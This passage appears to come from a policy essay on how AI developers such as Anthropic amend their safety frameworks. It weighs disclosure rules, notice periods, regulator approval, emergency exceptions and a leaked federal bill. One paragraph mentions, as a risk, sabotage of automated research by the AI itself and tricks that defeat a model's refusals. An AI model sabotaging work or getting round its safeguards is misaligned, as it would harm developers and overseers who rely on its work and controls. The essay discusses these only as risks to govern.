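However, Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair until somebody sets the first limit, but it is too harsh on the idea itself, because a limit can constrain developers even if they may later change it together.

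How well a limit held would depend on how the developers could change it. If each developer could veto loosening it, the most cautious one would protect it. If a majority could loosen it, the companies closest to the limit might vote to remove it just as they reached it. Competitors that agree to restrict their own products may also break antitrust law, so they might need a government to permit or lead the agreement.

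### A regulator, and the dispute over Anthropic's bill

A regulator could apply the same rule to every developer and penalize those that ignored it. OpenAI has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. The company wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, but testing a model is different from approving changes to a framework.

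Anthropic's ideas about regulation became controversial in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

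Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Evaluators with the power to approve amendments to safety frameworks would have the same incentive to be lenient if developers could choose among them.

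Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, though better on company security and the risks of automated AI research. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. SB 53's requirement to justify changes to a framework could therefore disappear unless the federal law included a similar one.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which recommends that third parties decide whether safety arguments are adequate. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

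Hashim suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Such targeting is a serious concern with any regulator whose consent a company would need to weaken its framework. But a power to refuse such changes is narrower than a power to block models, because a hostile regulator could only hold a company to rules the company had written itself. This could still do great harm if a rule had become impossible to meet, so developers would need a right of appeal to a court.

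### Replaying two amendments

The table applies the rules to two of Anthropic's amendments, assuming a notice period of 60 days.

| Rule | Excluding more insiders from the security standard (May 2025) | Dropping the unilateral commitment to pause (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| List of changes | almost no difference, because a redline showed the change | clear notice of 58 changes that the announcement left vague or omitted |
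| Reasons | almost no difference, because the policy's changelog gave one | a reason for each of 56 weakenings |
| Notice period | takes effect on July 13, after the release of Claude Opus 4 | takes effect on April 25, unless Anthropic publishes the draft in December |
| Rules tied to the model | does not apply to Opus 4 | does not apply to models already in training |
| Prior approval | delayed, then perhaps approved | weakenings delayed, some perhaps refused |
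| Legal minimum | blocked only if the law required protection against these insiders | blocked only if the law required a pause |

Outside confirmation of a competitor clause would have affected neither amendment, since Anthropic did not invoke such a clause.

In the first case, Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its public log, but it did in the changelog inside the policy. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little risk. For automated research, the danger was mostly sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

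This reason concerns risk rather than cost, so the amendment looks more like an ordinary revision than it does from the public log alone. The reason does not show whether Anthropic's controls would have met the old standard. An approver could also have challenged it, because a single thief could give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. Anthropic might have had a good answer, but no rule required it to give one before it released Opus 4.

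If the rules had been tied to the model, Anthropic would have had to judge its controls for Opus 4 against the old standard. It could have released the model on time if the controls passed. If they failed, it could have improved them or delayed the release, and the public would have learned that the amendment mattered.

Disclosure rules would have made less difference to the commitment to pause, because Anthropic defended that decision openly. They would have revealed smaller losses, such as Anthropic moving its security-audit commitments to another document. A notice period would have given people who had relied on the commitment to pause a chance to respond. Anthropic's staff had discussed the idea since January 2025, so the company could easily have published a draft two months early.

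By Zhu's count, version 3.0 added 26 commitments, strengthened four and weakened 56. If weakening a commitment had required prior approval, Anthropic could have adopted the additions and the stronger commitments immediately, but the weaker ones would have had to wait for approval. An approver might have accepted that one company could not reach the highest level of security alone, but still insisted on a pause as the default, with conditions for any exception.

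### Whether hard-to-change rules lock in mistakes

The main objection to these rules is that developers will keep learning that parts of their frameworks are wrong. Anthropic says it has found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". In 2024 it gave up fixed tests partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A regulator could be even slower to approve changes than a company's own board.

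In July 2026, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A regulator would have had to decide whether this decision weakened the rule or only explained it, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An asymmetric rule would address part of this objection. Developers could strengthen a commitment at any time and would need consent only to weaken one. But Zhu's figures imply that roughly one in six changes to existing commitments strengthened them in one respect and weakened them in another. If all of these needed consent, a developer might keep using a poor test because replacing it would take too long.

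A useful rule would require prior approval only for changes to the parts of a framework that determine what a developer must do, such as capability thresholds, required levels of protection and duties to halt. Developers could change their test methods without approval if they published the change and ran the old and new tests side by side once. Under this rule, Anthropic could have improved its tests in 2024 without approval, but it might still have needed approval to lengthen the interval between tests.

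Emergencies need a separate exception. Suppose a framework requires a certain filter, and the developer discovers that attackers can use it to extract dangerous information. Removing the filter would formally weaken the framework, but waiting 60 days would be reckless. Under the exception, the developer could make the change immediately and report it, and the change would expire after 30 days unless the approver accepted it. The exception should prohibit renewal without the approver's consent and cover only dangers that come from following the rule, because otherwise a developer could treat every competitor's release as an emergency.

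### Whether developers would promise less

If a developer can't easily loosen a commitment later, it has a reason not to make it, as happened with codes of ethics. A strict rule on amendments would encourage every developer to present its promises as mere goals, as Anthropic does in its safety roadmap.

Fewer ambitious promises could be a real loss, because such promises can do some good before a company drops them. Anthropic believes its old policy pushed staff to develop better safeguards, although the company later abandoned part of it. But people who rely on an ambitious promise may make worse decisions than they would have made with an honest statement of intent.

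A legal minimum would stop developers from promising almost nothing. Beyond that minimum, developers could label each commitment as either binding, which they could weaken only with consent, or a goal, which they could change after giving notice. Outsiders could then count the binding commitments. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public ratings, and that when one developer makes a specific commitment, others have a harder time calling it impractical. Raters could give extra credit for binding commitments.

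Binding commitments could also have an end date. A company that would never make a permanent promise to pause might make one that lasts a year, with no right to weaken it before then. People deciding whether to work for the company or trust its models would know how long they could rely on the promise.

Another objection is cost, especially for small companies. A critic of the stricter safety requirements that OpenAI wanted California to adopt told Fortune (2026) that the necessary staff, technology and committees would slow development and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies like OpenAI. The main duties in California's law apply only to companies with large revenues, and rules on amendments could have the same limit. Listing changes would cost companies of that size very little. Prior approval could delay a valuable release, which is a good reason to require approval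 only for changes to the most important commitments.
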